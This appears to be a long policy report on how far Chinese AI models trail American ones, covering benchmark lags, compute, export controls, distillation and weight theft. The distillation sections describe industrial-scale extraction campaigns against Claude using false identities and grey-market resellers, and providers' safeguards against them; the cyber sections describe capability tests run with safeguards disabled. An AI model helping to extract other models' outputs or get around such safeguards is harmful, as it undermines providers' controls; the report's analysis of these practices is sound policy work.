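| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
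| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro had caught up on the mathematics contests but was far behind on the last three tests. In CAISI's overall scores, GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

Part of the difference between these tests arises because once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can no longer differ by much. Suppose two models have ECI scores of 150 and 158, a typical gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. On an easy test, with a difficulty of 135 and a slope of 0.2, the formula predicts scores of 95% and 99%. On a hard test with the same slope and a difficulty of 155, it predicts 27% and 65%. The same eight-point gap in ability produces a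 difference of four percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

It also matters whether developers could have seen the questions. When a test is public, its questions may end up in the training data, or developers may practise on very similar ones. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares benchmarks to take-home exams, which are fairly easy to cheat on. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and most of the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used are also secret. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by eight to ten months on the private ones but four to six months on the public ones. Private tests may also cover harder or less common skills, so this difference does not prove cheating.

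The measured lag also depends on the field. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking and found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. The main comparison used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. An older AISI report, which covered AI in general and relied on other organisations' data, put open models four to eight months behind.

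Open models have gained most in programming. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculates the lag for each of 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. In coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures they fell further behind, and the average lag stayed just under five months. Someone who follows AI mainly through programming would therefore get an exaggerated impression of how fast China is catching up.

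Tests also go out of date. A test that separated the best models in 2023 is too easy for 2026 models, and a test hard enough for 2026 models would have given every 2023 model a score near zero. SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip and AI industries, therefore divides the history of open models into eras and judges early models by benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives the gap as a percentage rather than in months. It reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as a gap that had "largely closed". A percentage lead is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring scale. On the ECI, a model with 150 points leads one with 146 by 2.7%, which is three to four months of progress at the usual pace. If Epoch AI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would shrink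 to 0.3% even though the models had not changed.

The nonprofit METR avoids this problem by measuring the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called its report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

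### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and people immediately began arguing about whether China had caught up. In Moonshot's published results on 35 tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that within hours of the announcement, K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the coding table of Arena, a widely followed ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 within three points of Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task.

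But Moonshot had chosen the 35 tests. According to scaling01, 24 covered images or "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. None covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

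To estimate K3's lag, scaling01 found the American models just above and just below it on each scale and counted the months since they came out. This gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index. For the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the results available. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

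The difference comes partly from compressed scores and partly from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis's index cannot go above 100, so scores bunch together near the top, while the ECI has no maximum. Scaling01 corrected for this by stretching the index scores before converting them to the ECI, which cut the average error by 37%. The conversion gave K3 a predicted score of 158.3, almost three points above its preliminary score. Three points represent more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance, but one would also expect it from the mix of tests, because agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index and K3 was especially good at those.

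The lag is given as a range because developers release new models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely one with exactly the right score to compare. Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. This gives 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 on the ECI. The trend lines depend less on when any one model came out, but they would also hide a real breakthrough, so they underrate K3 if it was one.

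The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months also looks more precise than it is, because it treats K3's score as exact. Scaling01's 90% confidence interval for that score is 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, that interval means the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

*On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, estimates that K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six. Its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models. Its place in other rankings varied widely. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the research firm RedMonk noted that K3 came third on a well-known programming test but only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical agentic work.

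K3 was furthest behind in hacking. The British and American institutes' joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76.2% on average and K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

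In another test, the models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model succeeded six or seven times. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, so Chinese models seem to fall furthest behind when an attack requires many steps in a row.

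### What public scores leave out

Nearly all these comparisons start the clock when a developer releases a model. But the developer has the model before then, and in a race between states, what matters is what each side can use. The lag between the best models inside each country's laboratories is

internal lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay,

where each delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. If the public lag is five months, and American developers wait three months before releasing a model while Chinese developers wait one, the internal lag is seven months.

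Claude Mythos Preview shows how long an American developer can have a model before the public gets one as good. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public. Fable 5 scored 160 on the ECI, and Scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161. If a Chinese developer released an equally good model at the end of 2026, its lag would be under seven months counting from Fable 5's release, almost nine from the April announcement, and about ten from the start of staff access. The last figure is an upper estimate because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

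Chinese developers probably wait less before releasing their models than American companies do. Scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag. Scaling01 also suspected in July that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, unsure what the law would let them release. The length of the American delay is therefore uncertain. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those, so any estimate of the Chinese delay is close to a guess.

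Benchmark scores also don't measure a model's size or the cost of running it. Two models can score the same even if one is twice as large. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, while Claude Opus 4.8, which it beat on most of Moonshot's tests, probably has about 1.5 trillion. thezvi also considers K3 slow, and it uses a great many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Moonshot published scores for K3 working at maximum effort. K3 still cost less per task than its American competitors in Artificial Analysis's tests, but price is a poor guide to efficiency because companies set their own profit margins.

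The size of K3 matters most to a state that is short of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points lower than K3, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower than K3.

The hacking scores overstate how far behind Chinese models are for anyone limited to the public versions, such as a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on and will refuse many hacking requests, while K3 helped without refusing. But the American government could probably get access to the unrestricted versions, so the higher scores are the right ones for comparing states.

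### The position in late 2026

Both countries released better models in the autumn. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November at its maximum effort setting, but only tied with its competitors at the next setting down. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly on most of the tests that OpenAI published, at a much lower price.

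According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026), the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 had 368.

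| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. A lag quoted on the day of a release is therefore the lag at its lowest. The table also shows why "open" is no longer a perfect stand-in for "Chinese". Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December, and it was about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

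Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind, while scaling01's puts it less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's other index. A few days of the difference arise because Raschka counts from the publication of the weights and scaling01 from the announcement. The rest comes from using different scales and matching K3 to different American models.

On the ECI, K3 was 1.5 to 2.5 months further behind than on the Progress Index. If the same is true of K3.1 Pro, its ECI lag in early December was about five months, though this is a rough inference from one earlier model. CAISI's harder and partly secret tests might well show a longer lag, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three to eight months is a reasonable range for public models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

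Better measurement might not settle the political argument. In December, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, observed that evaluations had shown China months behind all year, while people in Washington kept describing it as catching up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes this partly to people counting other Chinese strengths, such as abundant electricity and many engineers, as progress at the frontier. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

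## What lets a follower catch up

Chinese developers appear to be three to eight months behind American ones on public tests, a smaller gap than their chips alone would predict. Some of their progress comes from their own research and some from the diffusion of American work. Any forecast of catch-up time depends on how much comes from each, because the leader can restrict some kinds of diffusion but can do little about a rival's own research.

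tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar division. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which rest on its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material, espionage and returning staff.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much compute and distillation each affect the gap. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese rent abroad. That alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which brings it close to the seven-month average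 that Epoch AI has measured.

### Converting compute into months

The conversion depends on effective compute, which combines how much computing power a developer has with how efficiently the developer uses it. A developer that doubles its chips and also finds a training method that needs half as much compute for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute. Calculating the lead then takes three steps.

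1. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Over t months it grows by a factor of g^(t/12).
2. A follower with equally good methods but only 1/R of the leader's compute has as much effective compute now as the leader had when its own was R times smaller.
3. The follower's lag is therefore the time the leader took to grow by a factor of R. Setting g^(t/12) equal to R and solving for t gives

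months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g).

If a 16-fold advantage amounts to a 13-month lead, effective compute must be growing about 13-fold a year. The table shows how much the length of the lead depends on that rate.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Lead if effective compute grows 6-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 15 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 19 months | 13 months | 10 months |
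| 50 times | 26 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 22 months | 16 months |

Even a very large advantage in chips produces a fairly modest lead. At 13-fold growth a year, each doubling of the advantage adds a little over three months. Faster progress also shortens the lead in months, because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently.

The growth rate is uncertain. A 2026 report by IFP suggests that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, total growth would be 13-fold a year only if developers' compute grew by 30% a year. If their compute tripled each year, total growth would be 30-fold and the lead would shrink to ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of three-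 to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

IFP's report also uses different figures from the ones ChinaTalk attributes to it. It puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the current lead at about eight months, and says that stopping distillation could add about seven more. A tenfold advantage would then equal a lead of 15 months, which implies growth of only about sixfold a year. The seven months are an estimate from American industry, which wants the government's help against distillation. The 13-month figure is therefore a reasonable middle value, but ten or 19 months would also be defensible.

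The formula also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's, so the 13-month estimate already allows for a great deal of diffusion. If better methods account for tenfold growth a year and the follower learns each one six months late, its lag would be about 18 months instead of 13. If China were cut off from every American idea, it might be well over 13 months behind, unless its researchers made the same discoveries just as quickly.

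The subtraction also works less neatly if the lag is measured from when a developer first has a model. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies' habit of holding back their best models adds about two months to the true lag, making it nine months. Distillation would then have recovered only four of the original 13 months. But ChinaTalk believes that China gains more than 6.5 months from American work, which would require the lead from compute to be worth more than 13 months.

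### Where China gets its chips

China makes only a small share of the AI chips it uses. In a Hudson Institute piece, Feith cites IFP's estimates of 2026 production, measured in equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's best AI chips. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, should produce between 62,000 and 160,000. The United States should produce about 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Feith thinks that ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

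Shortages of advanced chipmaking machines and very fast memory hold Huawei back, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for making the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. American rules have kept very fast memory from China since December 2024. Huawei had Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

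China gets around much of this by using foreign chips. IFP calculates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but has only about ten times as much available to use. With growth of 13-fold a year, the formula gives a lead of 18 to 22 months for the production advantage and 11 months for the advantage in available computing power. Access to foreign chips might therefore shorten China's lag by seven to 11 months, at least as much as IFP's estimate for distillation. The comparison is rough because production is measured per year, while the computing power in use has built up over several years. IFP itself expects only that an advantage of more than 100 times would add "several months".

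Chinese companies can buy some American chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip released in 2024. Older chips can still be useful at the frontier. According to IFP, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation in December 2025. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told its companies to hold off buying, but they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

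Smuggling is harder to measure. One network that 80,000 Hours describes moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, a small sum for this industry. IFP also suspects that Chinese buyers use intermediaries in other countries to order chips from foreign factories. Enforcement can work. After the US threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

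Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to the best American chips. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling them these chips, but did not stop them from renting the same chips abroad. Most of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers who had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia flew there from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

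The American government tightened these rules in the autumn of 2026, and on 16 November it announced further restrictions on chip sales. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that new limits on rentals had left data centres in the region with spare capacity, and that Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models also known as Z.ai, had reportedly delayed its releases. DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips. One reported delay is little evidence of how many months the new rules will set China back, and models already in training when the rules took effect will keep coming out for a while.

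Export controls have worked slowly. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had already bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best AI chip at the time by mid-2022. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one excellent model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving users.

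Chinese developers regard compute as their main disadvantage. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### What Chinese developers discover for themselves

Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries of their own. DeepSeek invented a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while running. It also invented a form of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, that needs less computing power. War on the Rocks attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and also considers Moonshot's work on large teams of AI agents homegrown. Judging by papers at the field's main conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese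 origin, although many work abroad.

This research would explain why China is seven months behind instead of 13 only if Chinese methods were about four times as efficient as American ones. A sixteenth of the compute would then do the work of a quarter, and the formula would give a lag of 6.5 months. Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence of a Chinese efficiency advantage in either DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.

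Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether laboratories with little compute might innovate faster. Scarcity forces them to use compute efficiently, and they lose less when a risky idea fails because their training runs are smaller. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and AI companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Some inventions also save more compute at larger scales, so they help compute-rich laboratories most. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

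Epoch AI concludes that rich laboratories probably innovate faster. It notes that companies with plenty of compute produced most of the famous advances, including the transformer (the basic design of modern language models) and reasoning models. Chinese developers also publish many of their discoveries, so American companies can use them too. A discovery that both sides adopt makes both more efficient without changing the ratio between them.

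### Ideas, staff and second-hand data

A follower can learn that something is possible just by seeing the leader do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did. Franck's committee had feared that revealing the atomic bomb would have the same effect. In AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked.

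The follower learns more when the leader publishes its methods. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how a model's ability depends on its size, data and compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that companies now disclose far less. They want companies to publish more again while keeping specific breakthroughs secret. They think this would do little to help China because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general science.

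Researchers also spread ideas when they gossip or change jobs. But people move in both directions. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions have stayed there, although more graduates of Chinese universities now remain in China. None of these sources estimates the effect of staff moves on a follower's lag in months. Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas favour the poorer laboratories enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

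A laboratory that learned a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. In practice it would also need experiments to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still have to do their own research even though they can learn from others.

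Ideas also spread among Chinese companies. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, industry insiders claimed that Moonshot built Kimi 2.5 on the foundations of DeepSeek's V3, and that Zhipu built GLM-5 on those of V3.2. One said people in their organisation believed that waiting for DeepSeek's next open release could achieve more than months of experiments. If these unverified claims are true, several companies can share one expensive piece of research, and a method that one of them learns from an American model soon helps the others.

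A follower can save money by buying training material late. Developers need many practice tasks for reinforcement learning, along with worked solutions from experts. American companies pay high prices for the newest material, and ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell it more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. If a follower pays a tenth of the price, it can spend the rest on something else. ChinaTalk gives this as one reason to think China gains more than 6.5 months from American work, but does not estimate how much the savings add.

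### How distillation works

A developer that distils a stronger model can choose questions that improve a particular skill in its own model. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do the same.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that the teacher model can help at several stages of training. It can write new practice material, show its step-by-step reasoning, clean errors out of existing data, or grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A good grader is especially valuable for long tasks, because it takes a very capable model to judge, for example, whether a large program still works after a complete rewrite.

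The leader has no better model to copy, so it must learn these skills by expensive trial and error. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip some of that trial and error by training on a stronger model's outputs. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, that model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

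Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much Chinese companies use its Claude models in this way.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Companies | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million, through more than 24,000 accounts |
| June 2026 | Alibaba-affiliated operators | Over 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June |
| September 2026 | Five Chinese companies | Over 180 million in five months, including more than 151 million by Alibaba in three |

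The June and September figures may overlap. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that nobody outside Anthropic has verified such counts. The counts also cover only what one company detected on its own service.

The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model. If the later exchanges were about as long, 180 million of them would contain roughly two to four trillion tokens. Much of that may be repetitive or useless for training, but a shortage of material probably isn't limiting the Chinese companies.

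### What the two governments say about it

The American government has made similar accusations. A White House memorandum in April 2026 described industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly based in China. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation on an industrial scale. The White House has also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories.

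Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the American accusations and warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back China's AI industry. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls distillation a widely accepted industry practice.

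They are right that the technique is ordinary, but the dispute is about permission. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider the campaigns a breach of their terms of service, because the customers were training competing models. CNAS also objects that some campaigns used false identities. Some Chinese researchers reply that American companies trained their models on other people's writing from the internet without asking.

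There is independent evidence that distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry with official encouragement. Many of the projects it found make small, cheap models for particular uses such as manufacturing, so they are little help in explaining how the best Chinese models reached their present level.

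### How many months distillation is worth

IFP's 6.5 months is equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Epoch AI's evidence roughly supports this. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only one part of the method used to train it. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, but do only slightly worse on many tests. In direct comparisons, people preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time.

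Epoch AI concludes that distillation might cut the compute a developer needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, though probably not by a factor of ten. At 13-fold growth a year, a twofold cut saves about three months, a fourfold cut 6.5 months, and a sixfold cut a little over eight. Saif Khan, who worked on IFP's recommendations, has estimated that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which implies a similar saving in time.

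The benefits of distillation vary greatly between skills. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of different sizes, even the smallest kept most of R1's ability on an easy mathematics test but lost much more of it on harder ones.

| Model | Size (billions of weights in use at once) | MATH (easier mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
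| Student | 32 | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A developer therefore needs a large student model to learn most of what a large teacher model can do, and large models need many chips. IFP argues that, for this reason, export controls also limit what China gains from distillation. The months China gains from foreign chips and from distillation cannot simply be added together, because losing one would reduce the value of the other.

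IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher model's answers don't always help the student model, because they can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned. Distillation also can't easily replace reinforcement learning, since a model learns some skills best from its own mistakes. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation helps a laboratory most when it has no training process of its own for a skill, and most distillation is fairly mundane work on existing data.

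Chinese models' strengths are only weak evidence for the theory. ChinaTalk points out that the largest campaigns targeted programming, where Chinese models are closest to American ones. But Chinese companies would have concentrated on programming anyway, because it is the most profitable skill to develop and answers are easy to check automatically. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence too, because they could have learned it from the internet, which is full of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote.

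A proper experiment on how much distillation helps would involve training the same frontier model twice, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the Chinese companies' data. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because it could help them close the gap but hardly overtake anyone. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This comes from a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, which doesn't say how many months the decision set the company back, but Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own decision.

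Without distillation, China would also look for substitutes. American companies get much of their best training material by paying experts in fields such as medicine and mathematics to solve problems and explain their reasoning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes this as distilling from people, and notes that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Hiring them would cost more than copying Claude, and China's industry for this work is less developed. Even if the 6.5-month estimate is right about the immediate effect, it may therefore overstate what China would lose in the long run.

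### Attempts to stop distillation

American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from users and run software that looks for attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models recognise as distillation and refuse to answer. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

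These percentages measure the data collected, which may not be proportional to the benefit to the distiller. A 90% cut to the 180 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would leave 18 million, still more than it disclosed in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, and a distiller would have to choose its questions much more carefully. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and it can only count the attempts it detects.

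Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A mathematical answer may be a single number that reveals little about how the model found it, but a programming assistant has to show customers its code and many of the steps it takes, and a rival can learn from those. Some resellers in China's grey market for access to American models also sell their users' conversations as training data. Martindale describes this trade as harder to stop than direct collection.

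The measures cost the companies money. Anthropic might lose 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. A company could protect a model completely by giving no outsiders access to it, but it would then earn nothing from it directly. American law also makes it difficult for companies to cooperate. Each company can see only the traffic on its own service, so IFP wants the government to assure companies that they can share information about distillation campaigns without breaking antitrust rules.

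By late November there were signs that the measures were working. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek was struggling with the hidden reasoning, and estimates that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine. New chip restrictions arrived at about the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which policy was responsible. War on the Rocks expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

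### Stolen weights

IFP thinks that well-equipped states could already steal the weights of a leading model, and says that American companies cannot prevent it.

The benefit of stealing a model would fade if the follower could only run it. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and steals the leader's newest weights. Its lag drops to zero, then grows by a day every day as the leader advances. After seven months, the follower's own programme reaches the level of the stolen model, and the lag is back to seven months. Over that period, the follower is on average three and a half months behind instead of seven. It would have to steal again to repeat the gain.

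Besides running the model, the follower could train the weights further, study the design, or distil from the model without the owner's limits or safeguards. How much this would help it catch up depends on its chips.

If the stolen model can do AI research by itself, the follower could use it to develop the next model, and the theft might permanently speed up the follower's programme. IFP expects foreign states to make such a model's weights a priority target. Even after the theft, a leader with more chips could run more copies of the model, so it would still progress faster if it also used them for research.

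Better security costs little compared with the damage a theft could do. IFP cites RAND estimates that a data centre built to keep model weights safe from the most capable states would cost $37 million to $50 million as a small prototype, or $277 million to $345 million at a size suited to a large organisation. These centres would run finished models, and a company would also have to protect the much larger data centres where it trains them. IFP wants the American government to build one secure centre now, so that companies could move their most sensitive models into it if necessary.

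## What forecasts of catch-up time assume

A forecast of catch-up time needs a target, a speed for the follower and an assumption about what the leader does in the meantime. People who agree about how far behind China is today can still disagree by a year about when it will match a particular American model. Nearly all published forecasts assume the United States keeps developing AI, so China can keep learning from it.

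### Extending the trend

The simplest method is to draw a line through the follower's past scores and extend it. In July 2026, scaling01 did this to estimate when China would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview scores 161 on the ECI. The line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Separate lines for two fast-improving companies reach 161 sooner, Moonshot's on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, both less than nine months after the announcement.

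A country can't reach a level later than its fastest company does, so these lines can't all be right. The company lines may overstate China's pace, because choosing the fastest climbers also selects companies whose gambles happened to succeed. The national line may be too flat. If Kimi K3 lay exactly on the Chinese trend, as thezvi believes, that trend rises by only about 8.5 points a year. In Epoch AI's data, the best Chinese score rose about 12 points a year between January 2025 and K3's release, or 16 points a year counting from November 2025. K3 was about six points short of Mythos Preview. Closing that gap would take four and a half months at 16 points a year, or eight and a half months at 8.5.

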